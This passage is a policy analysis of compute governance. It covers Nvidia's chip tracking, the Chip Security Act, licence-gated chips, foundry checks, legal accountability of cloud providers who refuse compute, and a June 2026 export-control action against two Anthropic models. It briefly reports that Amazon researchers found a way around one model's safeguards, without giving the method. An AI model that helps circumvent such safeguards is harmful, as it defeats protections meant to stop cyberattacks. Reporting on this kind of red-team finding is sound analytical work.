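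On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the program compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the program will show which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reported that the system covers more than 100,000 chips, which is only about as many as the single cluster in the earlier example of a 29-day training run. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed what will happen to a cloud company that refuses. Nvidia could stop selling chips to that company, but it could easily waive an unwritten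 penalty for a large customer.

Nvidia can make this demand through its contracts, without a new law, and could in principle also use them to require proof that a cloud company checks developers' safety certificates. Fleet Intelligence would not supply that proof, because it was designed to find chips and monitor their condition.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks on exported chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the act would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money.

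That month, the industry called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, though it doesn't show how well the program would detect a determined smuggler.

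Supporters have attached the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge of support after reports about Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the bill already contained the Act. According to Eastland's sources, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include it in the final version. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

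The final text was not yet public, but the sources said that the chip bills had changed little. A version from June, set out by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives a good idea of the details:

- *Duty.* Within a year, exported AI chips would need a mechanism that lets officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern.
- *Choice of mechanism.* Commerce could accept inspections, location checks based on signal delay, or regular statements from a trusted company, such as a US-headquartered one, that it still has all its chips.
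- *Records.* Commerce could keep a list of covered chips abroad, with the location and current user of each.
- *Limits.* Commerce could not use the Act to require physical changes to chips for location checks. The Act would not cover chips in the United States, or foundries that make chips designed by others.
- *Waiver.* Commerce could suspend the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and its other export powers were not enough.

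An American cloud company might comply by signing a statement that its chips are all accounted for, without installing any tracking software. The list of chips would be more useful to a safety regulator than the tracking, since it would show who was building large clusters abroad, though not who was building them in the United States.

### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

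Two 2024 reports developed this idea. They are *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A renewable licence would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a permanent key in the chip so that it can recognise the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority signs a licence that lets the chip run for a set time or carry out a set amount of computation.
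3. The chip checks the signature and counts down what remains.
4. If no new licence arrives before the old one runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

In RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 29-day training run would take about eight years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features when the customer pays for them.

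A safety regulator could tie the licences to a developer's certificate. If the certificate allowed 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s, each chip would receive a licence for 5 × 10^21 operations. At 40% utilisation, the licences would run out after about 146 days. This would enforce the limit even in a data centre owned by the developer, where no outside cloud company could intervene. But if the regulator was slow to renew licences, lawful work would stop.

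Most of the technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates the main proposals:

| Proposal | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Licences that use security features already in commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licences secure enough to withstand a government with physical access to the chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into a chip's circuits | Needs research and development |
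| Remote disabling by a government | Needs research and development, and speculative politically |
| Limits on fast connections outside an approved group of chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

"Needs research and development" means that an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. One design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential part of it. Ten thousand of these blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so space on the chip isn't the main obstacle.

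The time needed to deploy chips that require licence renewal is a bigger problem. If vendors started at the end of 2026 and kept to the timetable Ansari cites for on-chip meters, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already installed in data centres would not gain built-in off-switches, so a developer could keep using them until they were too old to compete.

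### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the regulator demanded documents and claimed to have information about a back door, a hidden way to control the chip. Nvidia denied that one existed.

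Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then argued against any built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August. He was responding to American policymakers who wanted them, as well as to China.

Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Anyone who gained control of it could disable the chips, which Nvidia says are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. He points to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project for encrypted telephones that let officials decrypt calls. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and few people trusted it. He also argues that customers would lose confidence in American technology.

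Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires none of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. That overstates the June version, under which the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require one. A vendor could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Commerce would keep its other enforcement powers. But the Action Fund is right that Reber's argument against kill switches doesn't apply to the Act's location checks.

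People who do favour remote disabling can answer Reber that a licence described in public law is not a secret back door, and that a law could exempt chips in hospitals and airports. Some proposals would publish the security processor's design so that outsiders could look for flaws, and would prevent any one government from switching off chips alone. These safeguards would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove the single point of failure. A thief who stole enough signing keys, or an attack that stopped the licence servers from issuing renewals, could still halt many data centres at once. The theft of wiretap-related data from telephone companies shows that the danger is real.

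| Objection | Location checks | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder could shut down computers | Only if a failed check stops the chip automatically | Yes |
| Extra software may contain security flaws | Yes, though the likeliest loss is information | Yes, and the flaws could stop the chip |
| A wrong reading could harm an honest customer | Yes, but an inspection can correct it | Yes, and the work may stop before anyone corrects it |
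| Customers lose control of their machines | Partly, if the check is compulsory | Yes |
| Foreign buyers may distrust American chips | Yes | Yes, probably more strongly |
| One government gains power over another country's computing | Limited to knowing where the chips are | Yes |

The objection about foreign trust applies to location checks. TRT World reported that China's regulator had also questioned whether location features could serve as back doors. Ansari regards the power to disable another country's computers as mainly a political problem, and says nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing that power.

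In his 2025 post, Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence no longer fits that description for the cloud companies that have to install it. The change shows that Nvidia will accept compulsory monitoring when the political pressure is strong enough, though it doesn't contradict Reber's case against kill switches.

### What can a foundry check?

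A foundry never sees a training run, and it may not even know who will finally use its chips, as TSMC discovered.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export rules. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC then halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip reportedly matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. If that is accurate, checking the name on the order failed to stop Huawei from getting chips on a very large scale.

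In January 2025, BIS made foundries look at the chip as well as the customer. They now had to presume that an advanced chip was meant for a data centre, and therefore subject to strict export controls, unless they could show otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways:

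- It could sell to a designer that BIS had approved or that qualified as authorised.
- It could package the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and verify the number of transistors.
- It could use an approved packaging company that verified the number.

The transistor limit was generally 30 billion, well below the H100's 80 billion. Counting transistors is a good test for a foundry because the count stays the same even if a customer gives a false company name. Packaging also matters because a company can join several small chips into one powerful processor after they leave the foundry.

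The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also tightened these checks. A designer based in China or certain other restricted countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer rely on the transistor count unless the designer is approved or authorised. The foundry must treat its advanced chips as controlled however small they are. The National Law Review (2026) describes this as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies obtained advanced computing power. The other two are renting it abroad and diverting chips through third countries.

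The change makes the rule depend more on who the designer is, so the rule works better against an openly Chinese company like Sophgo than against a front company that hides its owners. The change does not help the foundry find out whether any developer has tested its models.

A foundry could best enforce a safety law that sets conditions on a chip's design. For example, if the law required every large AI chip to include a renewable licence, a regulator would examine and approve the design, and the foundry would compare the files it received with the approved version before starting production. This would also cover chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres, which no outside chip vendor could check. CSIS reports that TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023, so its cooperation would cover most of the market.

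A foundry could do almost nothing about a particular developer's conduct. Advanced chips take months to make and package, and data centres then have to install them. If a developer failed a safety test and TSMC stopped making Nvidia's chips the same day, the developer's existing cluster would keep running, while every other Nvidia customer would face a shortage months later.

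## Which developers would a refusal of compute stop?

Unlike a foundry, a cloud company can stop an individual developer's training run. Whether the project then ends depends on where else the developer can get chips. One of Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper was that wrongdoers can't easily avoid it, but the largest developers that rent compute now have several suppliers each.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an online tracker of signed contracts, puts OpenAI's purchases at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Oracle has about 41% of OpenAI's total, the largest share, and Microsoft has about 34%. These figures count future capacity at face value, so they are only a rough guide to whose chips OpenAI uses today. OpenAI also keeps adding suppliers. In November 2026, TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, agreed to provide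 it with 457 megawatts of capacity with AMD chips over six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

Anthropic had to describe its suppliers in the prospectus for its planned share sale, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts. For developers that publish less, the best source is the research group Epoch AI. But its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five American developers, so the table marks the compute of Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba as unknown. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Musk said that xAI trains on SpaceX's Colossus 2 cluster.

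| Developer | Whose compute it uses | Outside providers | Would one firm's refusal halt it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented | At least five: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and TensorWave | No, only delay it | AIStockWire, Dina, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Mostly rented or leased | At least six: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda | No, though Google could delay it most | Tom's Hardware |
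| Google | Mostly its own | None known | No, and only a foundry could delay its next chips | Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* |
| Meta | Mostly its own, some rented | Number unknown | No, though a chip vendor could delay its expansion | Epoch AI, AIStockWire |
| xAI | SpaceX's | Unknown | Probably not, though a chip vendor could delay its expansion | Willison, Epoch AI |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered by Epoch AI |
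| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered by Epoch AI |
| Alibaba | Unknown, though it runs a cloud business | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered by Epoch AI |

The fourth column is an inference from the other columns, since nobody has tried refusing any of these companies.

### A renter with several providers

Suppose Amazon stopped serving Anthropic because Anthropic's safety certificate had expired. Training on Amazon's machines would stop, but Anthropic could resume it on another company's machines from the last saved copy of the model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across different clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. The software took years to build, so a smaller developer might find it much harder to move.

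Anthropic could also choose which work to give up. It runs its compute as a single pool, and at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. If Amazon cut it off over a training run that broke a safety requirement, Anthropic could cancel some experiments at Google and move the run there. Amazon's refusal would reduce Anthropic's total capacity but might not delay the run.

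Replacing the lost capacity is possible but expensive. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 cluster. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* describes access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, with lower fees while capacity increased in May and June. If those chips performed like H100s, they could finish the 29-day training run from the earlier example in about 13 days. A rich developer can therefore get a frontier-scale cluster within months, at least when a rival has one to spare. SpaceX had one because it had already moved its own training elsewhere.

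*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Partly as a result, its compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

A developer with several providers can still depend on one chip designer. By value, just over half of the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists are for chips that Google designs, including the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. If Google could also stop deliveries through Broadcom, Anthropic would lose far more from a refusal by Google than its Google Cloud contract.

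### The strict provider's loss

Musk has already claimed a right to refuse compute on something like safety grounds. He wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it might not be in the contract. SpaceX may not need such a condition, because from early 2027 either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice for any reason.

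Using its right to refuse Anthropic compute would be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. If SpaceX refused on safety grounds and Microsoft did not, Microsoft could take over some of that business. Anthropic would face a delay and perhaps a higher price, but it would not have to meet SpaceX's condition.

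Long contracts could reduce or increase a strict provider's loss. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the compute, so a provider with a contractual right to suspend service might keep collecting those payments while Anthropic paid another company for replacement chips. But Anthropic can end each of these contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire. A provider that cut Anthropic off without a legal or contractual right might therefore release it from its commitments, which in Amazon's case are at least $110 billion. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public.

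### A developer that owns its data centres

Meta and SpaceX wouldn't need a cloud company's permission to train on their own machines. Meta also rents capacity, and its providers could refuse to supply more.

In that case, the chip vendor is the main outside firm with any influence, and it controls only chips it has not yet delivered. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. If that continued, a company that could buy no new chips would fall behind rivals' largest training runs by a factor of four in one year and 16 in two. It could still train systems at its current scale, using better algorithms. A vendor's refusal would therefore work much better for enforcing a rule about future expansion than one about a run planned for next month.

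If Nvidia alone imposed a safety condition, its customers would have another reason to buy from AMD. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle already use AMD's newest racks, although AMD says demand exceeds its supply.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips for its own use. Forlini says the aim is to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with Anthropic. A safety law that covered only cloud companies would not apply to the companies that provide the sites or lease out the chips, even though some of them could still stop the machines.

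### When Google would have to refuse Google

According to Epoch AI, Google holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips Google designed. Nvidia could refuse to supply the remaining quarter, but Google could still train models on its own chips.

If a law required compute providers to check developers' certificates, Google's cloud division would have to check Google's AI division. Both answer to the same chief executive and shareholders, so a refusal would just be Google deciding to postpone its own project. An outside provider that owns shares in a developer at least has separate management and a contract with the developer.

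Self-enforcement also removes a check on the records. An auditor can check OpenAI's usage log against the bills from Microsoft and Oracle, but Google produces both its usage log and its chip records. A regulator would need other evidence, such as electricity readings or the number of chips foundries delivered, and would have to compare it with Google's total computing use, including search, video and cloud customers.

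A duty on Google could still be useful. The law could require a named executive to certify each large run, give outside auditors access to the run's records, and let the regulator order a halt directly. But Google would then be obeying the regulator as a developer, and owning the compute would add little except the ability to stop the run quickly.

### Providers abroad

A developer refused compute in one country might rent it in another. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. That 5% is still a third to a half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. It is enough for large training runs that American providers couldn't stop by refusing compute, though it isn't all in one place or available to one developer.

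Some developers also need much less compute. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, a model released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. It may need far more now, but a developer that needs only a few thousand chips has many more possible sources than one that needs 100,000.

US export rules don't fill this gap, because they apply to careful and careless developers alike. They restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies and, since November 2026, large rentals of these chips to them in data centres outside the United States.

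### Models that are already public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusing that developer compute no longer stops anyone else from using the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so a customer could run the model on one ordinary rented server. Smaller models can run on a personal computer without a cloud provider.

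*Beyond Training* adds that users can remove safeguards inside a public model by training it further. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud platform's filters, may still work, but only for people who use that platform. The paper cites a warning by a writer named Gomes that restricting access to public models without governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere.

If a developer plans to release a model's weights, a compute provider has to act before publication. It should ask for the final evaluation before the training run ends, because the developer needs hardly any compute to upload the weights.

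### Capability gained after training

Developers and users can also make a model more capable without the large training run that a provider would refuse. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that normally needs 10^26 operations of training needs only 10^24, because the model makes many attempts at each problem or reasons for longer. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could finish the smaller run in 29 days. The run would be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the order for compute would look ordinary.

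There is some evidence for this kind of substitution. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer left with a somewhat weaker model after a refusal might therefore get nearly the same results on some tasks by using more tokens.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. Google's Big Sleep system, which gives a language model tools for reading and debugging code, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Groups outside Google with far fewer resources have built similar systems, and once a design is public, anyone can copy it. The compute needed may be too small for a provider to notice. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, though few organisations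 have such data.

Compute still matters in all these cases. Goemans and colleagues say that extra inference can replace training only within limits, and they want rules for cloud services, software systems and agents in addition to checks on models. Someone who runs millions of long reasoning tasks needs many chips, which a provider can count and withhold, but refusal is least effective against someone who needs a dangerous answer only once.

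### What are delay and visibility worth?

A refusal can be useful even if it only delays the developer. Suppose a developer has four equal providers and plans a 90-day run that needs all of them. One refuses at the start, and the developer takes 60 days to replace it. The developer completes 45 days' work in those 60 days and the rest in another 45, so it finishes 15 days late. In 15 days, an evaluator could finish a missing test, or a regulator could ask a court for an order against every provider. The developer would need far longer than that to build the special buildings that the highest security levels require.

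Refusals can also alert the authorities if providers report them. The regulator would learn that a developer wanted a large cluster and had no valid certificate, and could then ask other providers about the same customer. Without reporting, customers can be hard to find even when they use well-known companies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. That case concerned export controls, but a regulator looking for uncertified training runs would have the same problem.

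*Beyond Training* likewise defends compute thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer attention, while denying that they are enough alone.

However, refusing compute to delay a developer can also make its work harder for the regulator to see. A developer that expects to be refused may build its own data centre or move to a country where nobody reports to the regulator. If it would train the model anyway, the regulator might learn more by requiring providers to report the training run and keep serving the customer. Refusal makes more sense when the developer can fix the problem quickly or has no comparable supplier outside the regulator's reach.

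### When would a duty on every provider work?

A uniform legal duty would stop strict providers from losing customers to lax ones if it covered every supplier a developer could realistically use. Covering only the five largest hyperscalers would not be enough. They owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the other 29% was about two to three times what OpenAI was using. Most of that remaining capacity already had other users, but a developer willing to outbid them might find enough for one training run. The duty would also have to cover SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda and the companies that lease dedicated equipment.

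Providers would also all have to apply the same test. If each decided for itself whether a developer was careful enough, developers would look for the most lenient one. Requiring every provider to look up the same certificate would remove that incentive. The regulator would still have to add up each developer's compute use across providers to detect a training run split among them.

If the law required a provider to stop service, doing so would also be much less likely to count as a breach of contract that let the customer leave.

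Congress could close much of the gap left by foreign providers by forbidding American developers to train without a certificate anywhere in the world, as well as forbidding American providers to serve them. Anthropic would then gain nothing by moving an uncertified run to a data centre abroad. That law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer using Chinese compute, so stopping its training run would require action by China's government or an international agreement.

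## To whom would a private enforcer answer?

A cloud company that stops serving a developer usually doesn't have to give reasons, hear the developer's side or offer an appeal. Amazon's standard agreement lets it drop any customer with 30 days' notice. A cloud company could therefore cut off a critic, or a rival to its own AI division, and call this a safety decision. The rule may not even be written down, as with Nvidia's reported 51% limit on sales to Chinese clients.

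Governments could also use providers to get results they couldn't lawfully order themselves. A US agency that shut down a company because its chief executive had criticised the president would violate the First Amendment. If an official instead phoned the company's cloud provider, and the provider cut the company off, citing its terms of service, the company might never learn about the call. The dispute over debanking arises from similar suspicions about officials and banks.

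### What protection does US law offer?

A developer could try four legal arguments. No well-known case has tested them on compute, so the answers below are inferences from cases about other industries.

| Argument | Provider refuses by choice | Provider refuses under a government contract | Law requires the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had a right to a fair procedure | No | Probably not, unless the government made the decision | Yes, against the government, if the law left the provider no choice |
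| Officials were punishing the developer's speech | Only if they coerced the provider | Yes, if they used the contract as a threat | Yes, if they used the law for that purpose |
| Congress gave public power to a private company | No | Probably not | Only if the provider decides without real government control |
| The refusal broke antitrust law | Possibly, if competitors agreed on it, but rarely if one company acted alone | The same, since a government contract is no automatic defence | Rarely, if federal law clearly requires the refusal |

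### When does a refusal count as the government's?

The Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure, or *due process*, before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Companies have no such duty unless a court treats their decision as the government's own.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients argued that they had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before New York nursing homes moved them to places that offered less care. The state regulated the homes heavily and paid the medical bills of more than 90% of their patients. The Supreme Court still ruled against the patients because doctors and nursing homes had made the decisions by their own professional standards. It held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercion or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice was really the state's.

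*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not apply to the non-profit, because running such channels is not something that only governments have traditionally done. Renting out computers has not traditionally been done only by governments either.

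A law that required every provider to refuse developers without a valid certificate would be different, because the provider would have nothing to decide. The developer could demand a fair procedure from the agency that issued the certificates. But if the law required providers to refuse any developer they considered unsafe, a court might treat each refusal as a private judgement, as in *Blum*, and the developer would then have less constitutional protection.

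### What if officials put pressure on a provider?

In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban the books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship.

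The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, because officials can't punish someone's speech by coercing a company to do it for them. A lower court later held that Vullo was immune from damages, so a plaintiff who wins on the principle may still get no compensation.

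*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such pressure can be to prove. Two states and five social-media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against the plaintiffs, six to three, because they had not shown that the officials probably caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

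A developer might find causation easier to prove than social-media users did. If an official called a provider on Friday and the provider cancelled a cluster on Monday, the developer would have one decision to investigate instead of thousands. But a provider whose contract had a vague safety clause could say it acted on its own judgement. The developer would also have to show that officials were punishing its speech. If the officials were really responding to a missing safety test, the developer would have to argue that training a model is itself a form of speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

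### Can Congress let companies judge their rivals?

The Supreme Court objected to that kind of power in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and the majority of miners agree on hours and wages that would bind everyone else in the industry. The Court struck this down because it gave private companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A law that let Google decide whether Anthropic's next training run was safe enough would raise a similar objection.

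Private companies can still help run a public scheme if an agency keeps control. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private company that calculates how much money a federal telephone subsidy needs. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

This argument would therefore be weak against a law that required providers to check official certificates. It would be stronger if providers wrote the safety standard themselves and no agency could overrule them. Even then, a court might say that a provider was choosing its own customers, as banks do when the law makes them refuse accounts, rather than regulating an industry. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1936.

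### When does refusing together break antitrust law?

A company can usually decide on its own not to deal with someone. If competitors agree to refuse the same customer, they may violate the Sherman Act, and the customer can sue for three times its losses.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is the case most like a refusal to supply compute. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, relied on private telephone lines to brokers who belonged to the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to say why. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange had a legal role in regulating its members, but held that it had broken antitrust law by cutting Silver off without notice, reasons or a hearing.

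Safety isn't a general excuse for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Later decisions are less strict about joint refusals. In 1985, the Court held that a buying cooperative of office-supply shops did not break the law merely by expelling a member without a hearing. It said courts should first ask whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A group of the largest cloud companies could well meet that test. They would run less risk if they published a common safety standard and each decided separately whom to serve.

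Antitrust law therefore protects developers best against a voluntary scheme that many providers join. It helps a developer much less when a single provider drops it, and a lawsuit may take years.

### Why is export control a weak basis for accountability?

Most US agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act. It generally requires them to consult the public before making a rule, give reasons when they reject an application, and warn a licence holder before withdrawing a licence. Courts can overturn arbitrary decisions.

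The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from almost all of these duties and from the sections on court review, according to the U.S. Code. BIS must still offer a formal hearing before it punishes a company for breaking export rules, but not before it tells a company that it now needs a licence or refuses to grant one.

Congress made the exemption because officials may need to stop a shipment before it leaves the country, and because their evidence may come from spies. These reasons are weaker when an American developer plans a training run months ahead and the main evidence is the developer's own test results.

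Companies that BIS restricts can still sue, but they face a much harder test. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. It disputed the finding and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers (D.C. Circuit, 2022). It had to show that Commerce had clearly overstepped those powers, not merely that the decision was unreasonable. It failed to get an injunction (MLex, *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case*, 2022). Moloney (2025) criticises such listings for long delays and a lack of transparency.

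The same court also ruled against FedEx in 2022. FedEx argued that Commerce shouldn't hold it liable for helping to break export rules when it didn't know what was in its customers' packages. The court held that Commerce had not clearly exceeded its powers. A compute provider that challenged a BIS penalty for serving the wrong customer could also lose.

An American developer could still bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned American company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. A developer could make a similar argument, but it might have to stop its work while the court considered the case.

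### What happened in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's compute providers, helped set off the dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least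 five other companies also called officials.

The next day, according to someone at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

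### What reasons did the government give?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. BIS sends these "is informed" letters privately to individual companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government doesn't publish them. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

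The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might help military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order nevertheless covered foreigners from every country, and that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

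It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because an expert could also reconstruct some of a finished program's source code, yet export rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

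Officials gave their reasons mainly through the press and social media. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and the government had acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. They considered the bypass dangerous because it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

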